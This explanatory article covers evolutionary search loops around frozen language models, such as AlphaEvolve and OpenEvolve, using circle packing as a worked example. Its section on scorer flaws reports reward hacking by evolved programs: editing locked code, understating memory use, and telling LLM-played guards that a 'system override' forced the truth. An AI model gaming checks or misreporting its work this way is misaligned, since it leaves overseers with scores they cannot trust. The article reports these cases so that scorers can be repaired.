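# Evolutionary search around a language model at inference time: how to build the loop, how to run it and what it adds

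## What an evolutionary search around a language model is

An evolutionary search around a language model is a program that sends one problem to a trained model many times, scores the answers, stores some of them and includes those in later requests. The model does not change during the search, so any improvement must come from what the program sends it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs this way, and Google's Co-Scientist searches for research hypotheses. The practical question is whether the search finds anything that simpler uses of the same model, at the same price, would miss.

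### What the model does when a program calls it

A language model is a neural network whose weights, a very large set of numbers, are set by training on text. It handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) describes training as practice at this prediction. To get an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the model produces a stop signal. This process is called sampling. Because each token is drawn at random, the same request can give different answers on different calls, and an evolutionary search depends on that variation.

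The prompt is the text the model starts from. If the weights stay fixed between calls, earlier attempts can affect the next one only through the prompt, which has limited space. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran an open model from OpenAI with room for 32,768 tokens, shared between prompt and answer. When they tried the same model inside OpenEvolve (2025), an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve, the prompts grew so long that many answers were cut off.

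A search loop uses two ways of prompting a language model. The first is few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains some solved examples and the model continues the pattern without any extra training. Lehman and colleagues planted up to five bugs in a tiny program and asked models to repair it. General models, steered by prompts or plain editing instructions, did better than a specialist model trained on examples of code edits. The second is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the answer can build on those steps. Recent models do this without being asked, in "thinking tokens" that come before the reply. In the search loop, earlier answers and their scores serve as the solved examples, and a program picks them instead of a person.

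### Four ways to spend more computation on one question

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer, though it still makes one attempt in one context window. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set their model to high reasoning effort and capped the prompt and thinking together at 26,000 tokens, which left room for the code.

Best-of-N draws N independent answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that scores best. If a single answer reaches some target with probability p, at least one of N does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a thousand answers, this probability is 63% if p is one in a thousand and 0.1% if p is one in a million. Best-of-N is easy to run in parallel, but later answers are no more likely to reach the target than earlier ones.

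Refinement repeatedly revises one candidate (a proposed answer) using feedback on that candidate. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, built such a loop in about 400 lines of Python. Each prompt contained the current best program, a scoreboard and the last twelve ideas with their outcomes, and a new program replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Over twelve versions of a geometry problem, the total score rose from 59.39 to 59.98 at a cost of $27.72. Nearly all of the gain came in the first five rounds, which cost $4.96. Sander also reports ten new records, but his starting program had already beaten all ten old ones before the loop began.

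The last option keeps a population, a store of many candidates, and builds each prompt from several of them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues set the two extremes side by side. Write d for the problem description, s for a starting solution and π for the fixed model:

- Best-of-N: answer i comes from π(· | d, s), with the same s every time.
- Evolutionary search: answer i comes from π(· | d, sᵢ, cᵢ), where a reuse rule draws the earlier solution sᵢ and the further context cᵢ from the record of all attempts so far.

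The answers are no longer independent, and p now changes from round to round. It rises if the stored candidates give the model useful information, but it can fall below its value with a blank prompt if they fill the prompt with near-copies of a mediocre idea. Much of the dispute over search loops is about which happens more often.

A fair comparison must also give each method the same token budget, counting all the text the model reads and writes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume about 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 of output per answer, so a run of 25,600 answers uses about 486 million tokens and costs around $500, including training. A loop that puts old candidates into its prompts reads more per call than best-of-N does, so giving both the same number of calls does not equalize their token budgets.

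### The generic loop

```
population = {seed, with its score and feedback}
while the token budget lasts:
    parent, examples = select(population)
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores and feedback
    candidate = model(prompt)
    score, feedback = evaluate(candidate)
    add candidate, score and feedback to population
return the best-scoring candidate
```

The six-line outline of the system in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) has the same steps. The loop has five parts.

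- **Proposer.** The fixed model together with its prompt. The stored candidate that the prompt asks it to change is the parent.
- **Scorer or judge.** A scorer is code that gives each candidate a number without asking a model. Where nobody can write such code, a model judge, meaning a language model that compares or grades candidates, takes its place. Careful users also set aside held-out cases, test cases that the search never sees, and measure the final candidate on those.
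- **Population.** Whatever the loop currently stores and may reuse. An archive is a population organised to keep different kinds of candidate as well as the top scorers. An elite is a candidate that stays because it scores best, overall or within its kind.
- **Selection rule.** The rule that picks parents and examples. Some systems split the population into islands, which evolve separately and exchange candidates only now and then.
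- **Feedback.** Everything the next prompt contains about how a candidate did: its score, error messages, or the remarks of a critic, which is a model (or a model's prompt) that writes out in words what is wrong.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) define these systems by nearly the same parts, and name independent sampling and greedy refinement among the baselines to beat. Both are simpler versions of the loop. If `select` always returns the seed, the loop is best-of-N started from the seed, a baseline that Novikov and colleagues ran under the name "No evolution". If the population holds one candidate, the loop is refinement. Asking whether evolution helps therefore means asking whether the full loop does better than these two versions.

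### The running example: 26 circles in a square

Place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With circle i centred at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the task is to maximise r₁ + … + r₂₆ subject to

- rᵢ > 0, rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle, which keeps it inside the square;
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair, which prevents overlap.

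That is 78 numbers to choose and 325 pairs to check. A computer can check the pairs in almost no time, but choosing the numbers is hard because many arrangements can't be improved by any small change and are still not the best. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635, and *EvoDuet* (2026) uses a published benchmark of about 2.635977. Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* has the public table of records.

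The problem is better as a worked example than as a way to compare systems. Scores have improved by less than 0.1% since 2.634, so strong systems score nearly the same, and the number of attempts is more informative than the final score. *ShinkaEvolve*, for instance, reports a new best after only 150 samples. The answer is also public, and one of the web queries that *EvoDuet* prints is for the coordinates of the known packing, so that the next program can use them directly.

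In most of these systems a candidate is a short program that outputs the circles' centres and radii. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints the usual seed, which places one circle in the middle, a ring of 8 around it and an outer ring of 16, then shrinks the radii until nothing overlaps. That makes 25 circles, so one of the 26 has no planned place. If the rings are at distances 0.3 and 0.7 from the centre, the spare circle is in a corner and every centre is moved to at least 0.01 from the walls, the radii add up to about 0.96. Most of the outer ring ends up against the walls with radius 0.01.

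In round one, the prompt contains the task, the seed program and its score of 0.96. It may also include advice. For example, the prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) gives the model the 2.635 target and a hint that dense packings tend to be hexagonal. Suppose three calls to the model return three programs.

- Program A lays out a 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 and tucks the last circle into a gap between four of them, where a radius of 0.041 fits. The scorer returns 2.541.
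- Program B stacks five rows of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 5 circles. The rows of five have radius 0.1 and the row of six has radius 1/12. The scorer returns 2.500. The stack is only 0.967 high, so a thin strip of the square stays empty.
- Program C uses 26 circles of radius 0.11, which would total 2.86 if they fitted. They overlap, and the scorer returns zero with a message naming the first overlapping pair.

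The loop stores A and B with their scores and drops C.

In round two, one call takes A as parent. The model tries to enlarge the small circle by 0.01, which forces its four neighbours to shrink by 0.01 each, and the score drops to 2.511. Another call takes B as parent and shows A beside it as an example. The model stops fixing positions by hand and writes a numerical optimiser that starts from B's rows and moves all 78 numbers. Zigzagging the middle row into the empty strip is enough to lift the sum to 2.507, and an optimiser can shift the other rows at the same time. *Escher-Loop* (2026) prints an evolved program that starts from a staggered layout with these same row counts and then searches outward in phases. Sander's optimisers matched the 26-circle record or came within a millionth of it.

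A loop that kept only its best candidate would have discarded B at the end of round one, which is a reason to keep a population. But a good model might well have written the optimiser from A, or without an earlier candidate to work from, so the population may not have been necessary.

### Where the idea comes from

Genetic programming, the oldest ancestor of these searches, evolves programs by random edits and recombination, but random edits usually break code. On the five-bug repair task of Lehman and colleagues, a standard random operator never fixed all five bugs in 100,000 tries. In 2015 Mouret and Clune described MAP-Elites in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The algorithm divides possible solutions into cells by features the user chooses and keeps the best one found in each cell, for example the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. *Evolution through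 Large Models* combined the two in 2022 by replacing the random edits with a language model and running it inside MAP-Elites. From one mediocre hand-written example, the search generated hundreds of thousands of working programs for simulated walking robots. In 2023 Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. FunSearch paired a frozen model with a scorer and an island population, and put two earlier programs in each prompt in order of score. After about a million samples, it found a larger "cap set" (a collection of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions than any previously known. In 2025 Co-Scientist extended the approach to hypotheses written in ordinary language, with model judges in place of a scorer. AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, evolves whole files of code and needs thousands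 of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

### Searches that also change the weights

A related family of methods trains the model during the search. TTT-Discover, the system in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, adds one step to the loop above. After each batch of 512 answers, it adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable, and it does this 50 times on a single problem. The paper compares a frozen model to a student who can never take in the ideas behind an assignment, and its results give the comparison some support. On an Erdős problem where a lower number is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 with an open model, against AlphaEvolve's 0.380924.

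Later work has weakened the inference that frozen models are the bottleneck. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) added a memory to a fixed-weight search and got better results than weight updates across two frameworks, three models and five tasks. It used 83–85% less computation in the runs where this was measured. The earlier loops may therefore have fallen short of what a frozen model can do because they carried forward too little from previous attempts.

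Some methods fit more than one family. *HarnessTTT* (2026) sorts methods by whether they change the model or something outside it, but its own method combines the two. It freezes the model that does the work and trains a separate model to propose changes to the setup around it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) likewise trains a small model to guide a large frozen one that writes the solutions. The term "search loop" is best kept for methods that change no weights. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*. They ran OpenEvolve entirely on pretrained models and settled three previously unknown values in graph theory, spending $15 to $30 on each case they tried.

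## Choosing what to search over and writing the scorer

Building a search loop requires deciding what a candidate is and how to score it. In later comparisons with simpler searches, restating the problem changed results more than changing the search method did, so it makes sense to settle both choices before tuning anything else.

### The object, a program that builds it, or a program that looks for it

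For the 26 circles, a candidate could be the layout itself, written as a list of 78 numbers; a program that builds one layout, like program A with its 5 × 5 grid; or a program that searches for a good layout, like the optimiser that grew out of program B. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) draws the same distinction for matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, searched directly for the lists of numbers that define a multiplication method, whereas AlphaEvolve evolved code that finds such lists.

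Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and explain why they searched over programs. Suppose the goal is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four. An ordinary local search starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. It often stops at a messy network that no single change can improve. Many of the best networks have a short description in code, and many different programs produce the same network. The messy dead ends may have no short description, so a search over programs may avoid most of them.

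The drawback is that a model call takes far more compute than changing a link, so on problems with a fast scorer the local search can win by trying many more candidates. Georgiev and colleagues addressed this with what they call search mode, in which each candidate is itself a search program. The scorer runs the program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and gives it the score of the best object it finds. If checking one circle layout takes a tenth of a millisecond, each model call then leads to up to a million checks instead of one. The processor time is also easy to predict, since 1,000 programs run for 100 seconds each take about 28 hours on one processor.

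One approach starts each new program from the best object found so far and scores it on how much it improves that object. Programs that explore widely tend to do well early, while programs that make fine adjustments do well later. The loop must store the best object as well as the programs, because the last program may get nowhere from a random start. The evolved programs are hard to interpret, but mathematicians can still study the objects the programs find.

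On the first problem they tried, the team asked the model for a mathematical function directly. Model calls were the bottleneck, so they scored thousands of altered versions of each function to get more out of every call. That forced their own crude search on the system, and it did badly. On closely related problems, search mode improved every earlier bound they attacked. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced AlphaEvolve users also prefer search mode. On the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the system did better when users asked for a time-limited search than when they asked directly for the positions of the spheres.

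Search mode yields one good object for one size of problem. Georgiev and colleagues used a generalizer mode to get a rule that works for every size. In this mode, the program takes the size n as input and its score is averaged over many values of n. On the puzzle of how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table, the system found the correct formula, half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, within one or two rounds. The model may have recognised this famous formula, even though the prompt disguised the puzzle as a scoring function. On harder problems, the team got more general programs by showing the model earlier solutions only for small n.

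A search that only finds objects can still help prove a general theorem if the object is part of the proof. *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025) describes such a search for the problem of splitting a network into four groups with as many links as possible between groups. Proofs that this problem is hard even to approximate rely on a "gadget", a small network that translates a known hard problem into this one. A program can check a gadget because it is finite, and a better gadget strengthens the theorem for networks of every size. AlphaEvolve found a 19-node gadget that lowered the approximation factor proven hard to achieve from 0.9883 to 0.987.

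### Results on the 67 problems

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in 36, which leaves eight where it fell short. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team, who were not experts in many of the fields, needed a day or two.

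The gains were mostly modest. The side of the smallest cube known to hold 11 unit cubes fell from about 2.912 to 2.895. Some of the new records were also soon beaten. On a problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, the system raised a lower bound from 1.14465 to 1.1584, and mathematicians then reached 1.173077 with methods closer to the older ones. The matches include problems whose answers the model probably remembered, such as inequalities where the best function is the bell curve. Georgiev and colleagues ran no simpler search with the same amount of compute, so the counts measure what the whole system can reach, not how much the population contributed.

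Their most striking use of generalizer mode was the Kakeya problem over finite fields. For a prime p, the numbers 0 to p − 1 form a finite field when arithmetic wraps around at p, and in three dimensions they give a space of p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is how small one can be. The scorer measured each program's sets for many large primes and averaged their sizes as fractions of the whole space. AlphaEvolve found sets of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms but was less precise about the rest.

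A scorer can test only finitely many primes, so the general claim needed a proof. Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, derived the formula and a proof, and the team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case AlphaProof, another Google system, turned the argument into a proof that passed the Lean proof checker. In four dimensions, Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves and gave no exact formula to compare with the data. AlphaProof could not handle it, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. The four-dimensional construction was close to a published one that the team had not supplied.

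Hints from experts made a large difference, most clearly on the Nikodym problem, a relative of Kakeya, in a plane of q² points. Without hints, the system found sets that leave out roughly q log q points. The team then reran the same experiment, adding to the prompt only that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points exists, without giving a construction. The system immediately found sets that leave out a fixed fraction of that number, and it later matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million.

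Other hints carried more content:

- For sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a whole range, the system could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 until the team showed it code for a classical construction. It then reached 2.6390.
- On a 64 × 64 grid, the task was to choose as many points as possible with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 and suspected that 112 was possible, but months of attempts failed. With advice about near-symmetry and about placing points near the edges, AlphaEvolve found 112 after a few days.
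- For a long sequence of plus and minus signs that stays balanced in a certain sense, a hint nearly doubled the length from 200 to 380. The known optimum is 1,160.

These are before-and-after comparisons of individual experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction was the same nearly every time. Georgiev and colleagues also found that subject experts always got much better results from the system than other users did.

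A stronger model helped less consistently. One problem was run 50 times with a cheap model and 20 times with an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per token read and 30 times as much per token written. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were equally long, it was roughly 7 to 15 times cheaper overall. But twice as many calls also require twice as much scoring, so the saving shrinks when scoring is most of the cost. On the Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that mixed in a cheaper model beat runs that used only the best one, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

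### What a scorer needs

A good scorer uses little enough compute to run on every candidate, gives partial credit, and makes it hard to score well without achieving the wanted result. If the candidate has to work on new inputs, you also need held-out cases.

Speed and reliability often conflict, and the usual solution is to use two checkers. Nagda and colleagues had AlphaEvolve speed up the gadget checker by a factor of 10,000, which let the search explore much larger gadgets. They then checked the final gadgets with the original slow algorithm, so an error in the fast version could waste effort but not produce a false theorem.

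Partial credit matters because a pass-or-fail score doesn't separate near misses from other failures. Georgiev and colleagues looked for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. They scored each arrangement by adding up the squared difference between the actual and required distance for every pair, rather than by counting the touching pairs. The total fell to about 10⁻²³ in two hours, close enough to zero that a rigorous proof could start from that arrangement. With eight cylinders the total never fell below 0.003, which suggests that seven is the limit.

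The scorer for the 26 circles gave program C zero because its circles overlapped, the same score as a program that crashes. A graded version subtracts the overlap instead. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of circles i and j, and let o be the sum of rᵢ + rⱼ − dᵢⱼ over every pair where it is positive. The layout then scores r₁ + … + r₂₆ − o. Shrinking circles can remove each overlap while reducing the sum of the radii by no more than that overlap. Every overlapping layout therefore has a legal version that scores at least as well, so no illegal layout can beat the best legal one. The scorer can penalise circles that extend past the walls in the same way. Subtracting 2o instead of o makes the legal version score strictly higher, so removing the remaining overlap this way always raises the score.

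Held-out cases matter for programs that must generalise. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad about covering an n × n grid with rectangular tiles so that each row and column keeps exactly one uncovered square. They asked for a method that works for every n, but the scorer tested only perfect squares. The program it found was optimal on all the perfect squares but erratic on other sizes. Testing a few other values of n would have exposed this during the run. In general, programs tend to score higher on the cases used in the search than on held-out cases.

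Larger test cases have limits too. On a problem about sums and products, the system built sets that beat the expected growth rate for primes near a billion. The mathematicians attributed the advantage to the sets' modest size and concluded that it would disappear as the primes grew. The circle problem needs no held-out cases because the layout itself is the result and only has to pass an exact check.

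### Flaws in the checker and how to repair them

A search loop keeps whatever raises the score, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scorer. If the circle scorer checks for overlaps but doesn't count the circles, a 10 × 10 grid of circles with radius 0.05 scores 5.0, almost double the record.

In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the candidates were rules for deciding which parts of its stored context a language model should keep when memory is short. The scorer did not check that the list a rule returned fitted the memory limit, and the search found rules that kept everything. In another run, a program gained its score by changing code that was supposed to be locked. OpenEvolve marks the part of a program that the model may edit, but it did not enforce the markers when the model replied with edits, and its default prompt did not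 mention them. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one from the same run. A scorer should therefore check the type, length and range of everything it receives, and the loop should restore locked code before each test.

A scorer should also measure each program's resource use itself. The first attempt in *Vulcan* (2025) evolved rules for managing a data cache and let each program report how much extra memory it used, which the programs consistently understated. After 50 rounds, the best programs appeared to beat a standard rule by 3% to 5.1%, but part of that gain came from the understated memory use.

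Approximations in the scorer are another weak point. When Georgiev and colleagues first asked for functions directly, they estimated an integral numerically, and the system always ended up proposing a wildly irregular function that made the estimate wrong and got an impossibly good score. They fixed this by allowing only step functions with fixed step widths.

A subtler case involved plotting networks by how many links and triangles they contain and tracing the lower edge of the possible region. The scorer joined the candidate's points with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath. The true edge bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two real networks can pass below it, where no network exists. The search found placements that cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The team noticed because the score beat the proven optimum. They replaced the straight lines with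 a known inequality that never cuts below the true edge, and the search converged to the right curve. A new scorer is worth running first on a problem with a known answer, because a score better than the known optimum shows that the scorer is flawed.

A scorer's allowance for rounding errors can create a false record. If the circle scorer tolerates violations of up to 10⁻⁶, a program can enlarge every radius by half that amount, which adds 26 × 0.0000005 = 0.000013 to the total. That is more than the millionth by which some of Sander's optimisers missed the 26-circle record. The fix is to shrink all the radii slightly at the end and check the result in exact arithmetic.

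Scorers that contain a language model are especially easy to fool. Georgiev and colleagues set up a game in which programs identified a hidden function by questioning a cheap model that had access to it. The best programs phrased a question so that the model revealed the formula. The team then limited the model's answers to yes and no, which stopped the leak, though the model still got many answers wrong. In a logic puzzle, cheap models played three guards, one truthful, one lying and one truthful only on certain questions. A logically perfect strategy should have earned $110 every time but averaged $83, because the guards misinterpreted the convoluted questions. Later programs told the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth, and earned the full $110. Those were also yes-or-no questions, so restricting the answers would not have prevented this.

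Some flaws show up before the search starts. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Their interface drafts the scorer for the user, and in internal tests its first drafts were often wrong. Before launch, the interface makes users try the scorer on sample programs in a closed environment, and a critic scans the setup for known exploits.

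Other flaws in the scorer appear only once the search is running. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), starts a separate model session for each candidate that passes its tests. That session reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer, and the loop never uses a flagged candidate as a parent. Otherwise, one candidate with an inflated score could dominate selection and fill the population with copies of its trick. The check requires an extra session per passing candidate and works only if the model recognises the trick.

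### Dropping weak candidates early

Most candidates are poor, so a loop can save compute by rejecting them early. In staged evaluation, also called a cascade, every candidate takes a quick test and only the best go on to the full one. If the quick test takes *a* units of compute, the full test takes *b* and a fraction *f* of candidates passes the quick test, the average compute per candidate is *a* + *f*·*b* instead of *b*.

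*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) tested candidate codes for protecting quantum computers from errors in three stages. The first stage took two seconds to check on two small cases whether a code could store any information, and it eliminated about 30% of candidates. The second took 30 to 60 seconds to estimate how many errors the code could withstand. The third calculated that number exactly in about ten minutes, and the search ran it on only about 400 of some 200,000 candidates. This took 67 hours of computing, whereas running it on every candidate would have taken almost four years.

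The quick test can also steer the search. Both small cases had a dimension divisible by three, which may have favoured codes built around that number. All the evolved designs failed at two larger sizes, and the paper suggests the screening was part of the reason. Varying the screening cases is safer, as is running a few rejected candidates on the full test.

The passing mark can be fixed or relative to other candidates' scores. *Large Language Model-Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) evolved parts of an optimisation method that repeatedly removes and rebuilds parts of a solution. A candidate ran for 500 steps on small problems and went on to 1,000 steps on the full set only if it ranked in the top 20% of all candidates tested so far. A relative mark rises as the population improves, whereas every candidate eventually passes a fixed one.

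Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, measured how much evaluation a cascade saves. Their candidates were scaffolds, programs that control how a language model searches for information and combines its answers. Each run made 80 candidates, and the full test had 300 questions. The cascade tested every candidate on 20% of the questions and used the rest only for those that reached a top-quarter mark. If a quarter of candidates were promoted, this would take 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 40% as much evaluation as full testing. It took about 55%, possibly because more than a quarter of later candidates cleared a mark set by earlier ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, the chosen program scored 69.5% on unseen questions against 69.7% with full testing in one evolution framework, and 70.1% against 70.9% in another. With three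 runs per setting and wide variation between runs, those differences are too small to matter.

They also tried withholding scores during the search and testing the candidates only at the end. The chosen programs averaged 67.8% and 64.0%, so feedback during the search added about two points in one framework and seven in the other.

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Scores from a limited number of questions are noisy, so choosing the highest score favours lucky candidates. Suppose a loop produces 50 programs that all have a true accuracy of 40%, and tests each on 100 questions. Each program's number of correct answers has variance 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24, so its score has a standard deviation of √24 ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

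The best of the 50 scores is below 40 + 4.9z only if all 50 are. Each is below it with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve, so all 50 are with probability Φ(z)⁵⁰. This equals one half when Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/50) ≈ 0.986, or z ≈ 2.2, so the median best score is about 50.8%. The average best score is slightly higher, at about 51%, which is 2.25 standard deviations above the mean of a single score. On 100 new questions the winner should score about 40% again, because its true accuracy was never higher than the others'.

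The table shows the average best score when every candidate's true accuracy is 40%.

| Candidates | 100 questions each | 400 questions each | 1,600 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5% | 43.8% | 41.9% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| 1,000 | 55.9% | 47.9% | 44.0% |

Halving the false gain takes four times as many questions. Longer searches make it worse, though slowly.

The lucky score also affects later steps of the loop. Suppose the loop replaces its best program only when a new one scores higher, and the current best has a lucky 51%. A new program with a true accuracy of 45% is a real improvement, but it will score above 51% only about one time in ten. The loop will probably discard it and keep asking the model to modify the lucky one.

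Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is some evidence of a better program. If true accuracies vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points, their variance is 9, while the variance of the noise is 24. A candidate's expected true lead over the average is then 9/(9 + 24), or 27%, of its measured lead, so one that scored 51% has an expected true accuracy of about 43%. The first stage of a cascade is even noisier. On a 20-question screening test that passes the top quarter, a program with a true accuracy of 45% in a field of 40% programs passes only about four times in ten.

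Testing every candidate on the same questions makes comparisons less noisy. The difference between two programs' scores has variance (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)/k, where k is the number of questions, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of each program's result on a single question, and c is the covariance of those results. Related programs tend to fail on the same questions, so c is usually positive. If two programs each have a true accuracy of 40% and their results have a correlation of 0.7, testing both on the same 100 questions instead of separate sets of 100 reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 6.9 points to 3.8.

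Luo and colleagues tested this by replaying 24 finished searches and scoring most candidates on only 60 of the 300 questions. They then looked at pairs of programs whose full scores differed by at most three points. When each program got its own random questions, the scorer ordered 62.6% of these pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving every program the same random questions raised this only to 64.9%. Giving every program the same questions, but choosing ones that some programs had got right and others wrong, raised it to 73.2%.

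Programs scored on the same questions still need a retest, since a program can be lucky on those questions. In the example above, the loop could retest its five best programs on 400 fresh questions each. That adds 2,000 program runs to the 5,000 already done, and if all the programs are equally good, the winner's average score drops from 51% to about 43%. An unbiased estimate of the winner's score requires one more test, on questions that weren't used to choose it.

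Luo and colleagues retested the candidates in rounds. They compared all of them on a few questions, dropped the weaker ones and gave the rest more questions, until the last eight had answered all 300. Without this retest, the chosen program did worse on all four benchmarks, by 1.7 points on average. The retest raised the cost of testing from about 27% to 44% of the nominal cost of testing every candidate in full.

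## Generating new candidates: one round of AlphaEvolve

In their white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe how AlphaEvolve generates new candidates for the scorer, from the file the user writes to the changed program that is stored. The example is again the 26 circles.

### The seed program

The user supplies a program that already runs. Special comments in the code mark the start and end of each block that the model may change. The remaining code is fixed and connects those blocks to a function called `evaluate`, which runs the program and returns one or more named scores, where higher is always better. For the circles, the file might look like this:

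```python
# start of editable block
def place_circles():
    # one circle in the middle, a ring of 8, a ring of 16, one spare in a corner
    ...
    return centres, radii
# end of editable block

def evaluate():
    centres, radii = place_circles()
    return {"sum_of_radii": check_and_add(centres, radii)}
```

The seed can be crude, even a function that returns a constant, as long as the whole file runs. How much code to mark matters more. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a file in any programming language. A larger block lets one answer change several parts that depend on each other, such as an optimiser and the quantity it minimises. But it also lengthens every prompt and gives the model more chances to break working code.

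Marking too little code for AlphaEvolve to change can also prevent improvement. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used the system to speed up software that computes on encrypted data. When they targeted isolated routines, such as polynomial multiplication, the complete operation got no faster. After they let it change a larger part of the code and scored the complete operation, the running time of that operation fell from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds.

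### Choosing programs and assembling the prompt

Each round starts with a draw from the database of scored programs. The draw returns one parent and a few other programs as inspiration. Suppose that in round two it returns program B, the stacked rows, as parent and program A, the 5 × 5 grid, as inspiration. Following the sample that Novikov and colleagues print, the prompt would then contain, in this order:

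1. a role, which is to act as an expert software developer and improve the code step by step;
2. earlier programs that did well, each under its scores, here program A with 2.541;
3. the program to change, also under its scores, here program B with 2.500;
4. the format for changes, with an example and a reminder that changes must fit together, so that a new setting, for instance, also needs a line that defines it;
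5. the request for a new idea that improves the code.

Users can add explanations, equations, code and whole research papers to the prompt. The expert hints that helped so much on the 67 mathematical problems were added this way. Users can also write several wordings for a part of the prompt and have the system pick one at random, so that the same parent doesn't always lead to the same prompt.

Every extra program in the prompt makes the call more expensive. Suppose each program is 3,000 tokens long, the instructions take 1,000, and the model writes 10,000 tokens of thinking and a 500-token answer. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a call with only the parent program costs as much as 4,000 + 5 × 10,500 = 56,500 input tokens. Four more programs add 12,000, or 21%. If scoring is free, they are worth including only if they raise the chance of an improvement by more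 than 21%. If scoring is expensive, a much smaller increase is enough, because a candidate costs the same to score with or without the extra programs.

AlphaEvolve can also evolve the instructions in its prompts. In a separate step, a model suggests instructions and context for later prompts, which the system stores in their own database and evolves alongside the programs. This can help because the user's first wording may be poor, and because useful advice can change during a run, from trying other layouts early on to polishing the last digits later. Good instructions are hard to tell from bad ones. Suppose one instruction leads to an improvement in 2% of calls and another in 1%. After 200 calls with each, we would expect four improvements from the first and two from the second, but the worse instruction will do at least as well as the better one about one time in four.

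Gorantala and colleagues used a simpler method, in which the system drew one instruction at random from a fixed pool of four. One called for ways to move less data, another for ways to keep array shapes constant, and a third for ways to hide memory delays behind computation. The fourth was open-ended. Their prompts also listed the chip's speed and memory limits. After each test, the system gave the model the score along with measurements of where the program had spent its time and memory, to show the bottleneck.

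### Edits or a full rewrite

The model can answer with edits or with a complete new version of the code. An edit consists of a passage copied exactly from the parent and the text that replaces it. In the white paper's sample, the parent is a program that trains an image classifier. The model first explains in a few sentences why the network is too small. It then gives two edits, one that replaces three network layers with six and one that changes the training method. The system applies both to the parent and sends the result to the scorer.

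Edits save tokens and leave the rest of a working program unchanged. In the example above, a full rewrite would take 3,000 output tokens instead of 500, which raises the cost of a call with four extra programs from 68,500 to 81,000 units. The increase is only 18% because thinking tokens make up most of the cost. Without them, a call that rewrites the program would cost 68% more than one that edits it.

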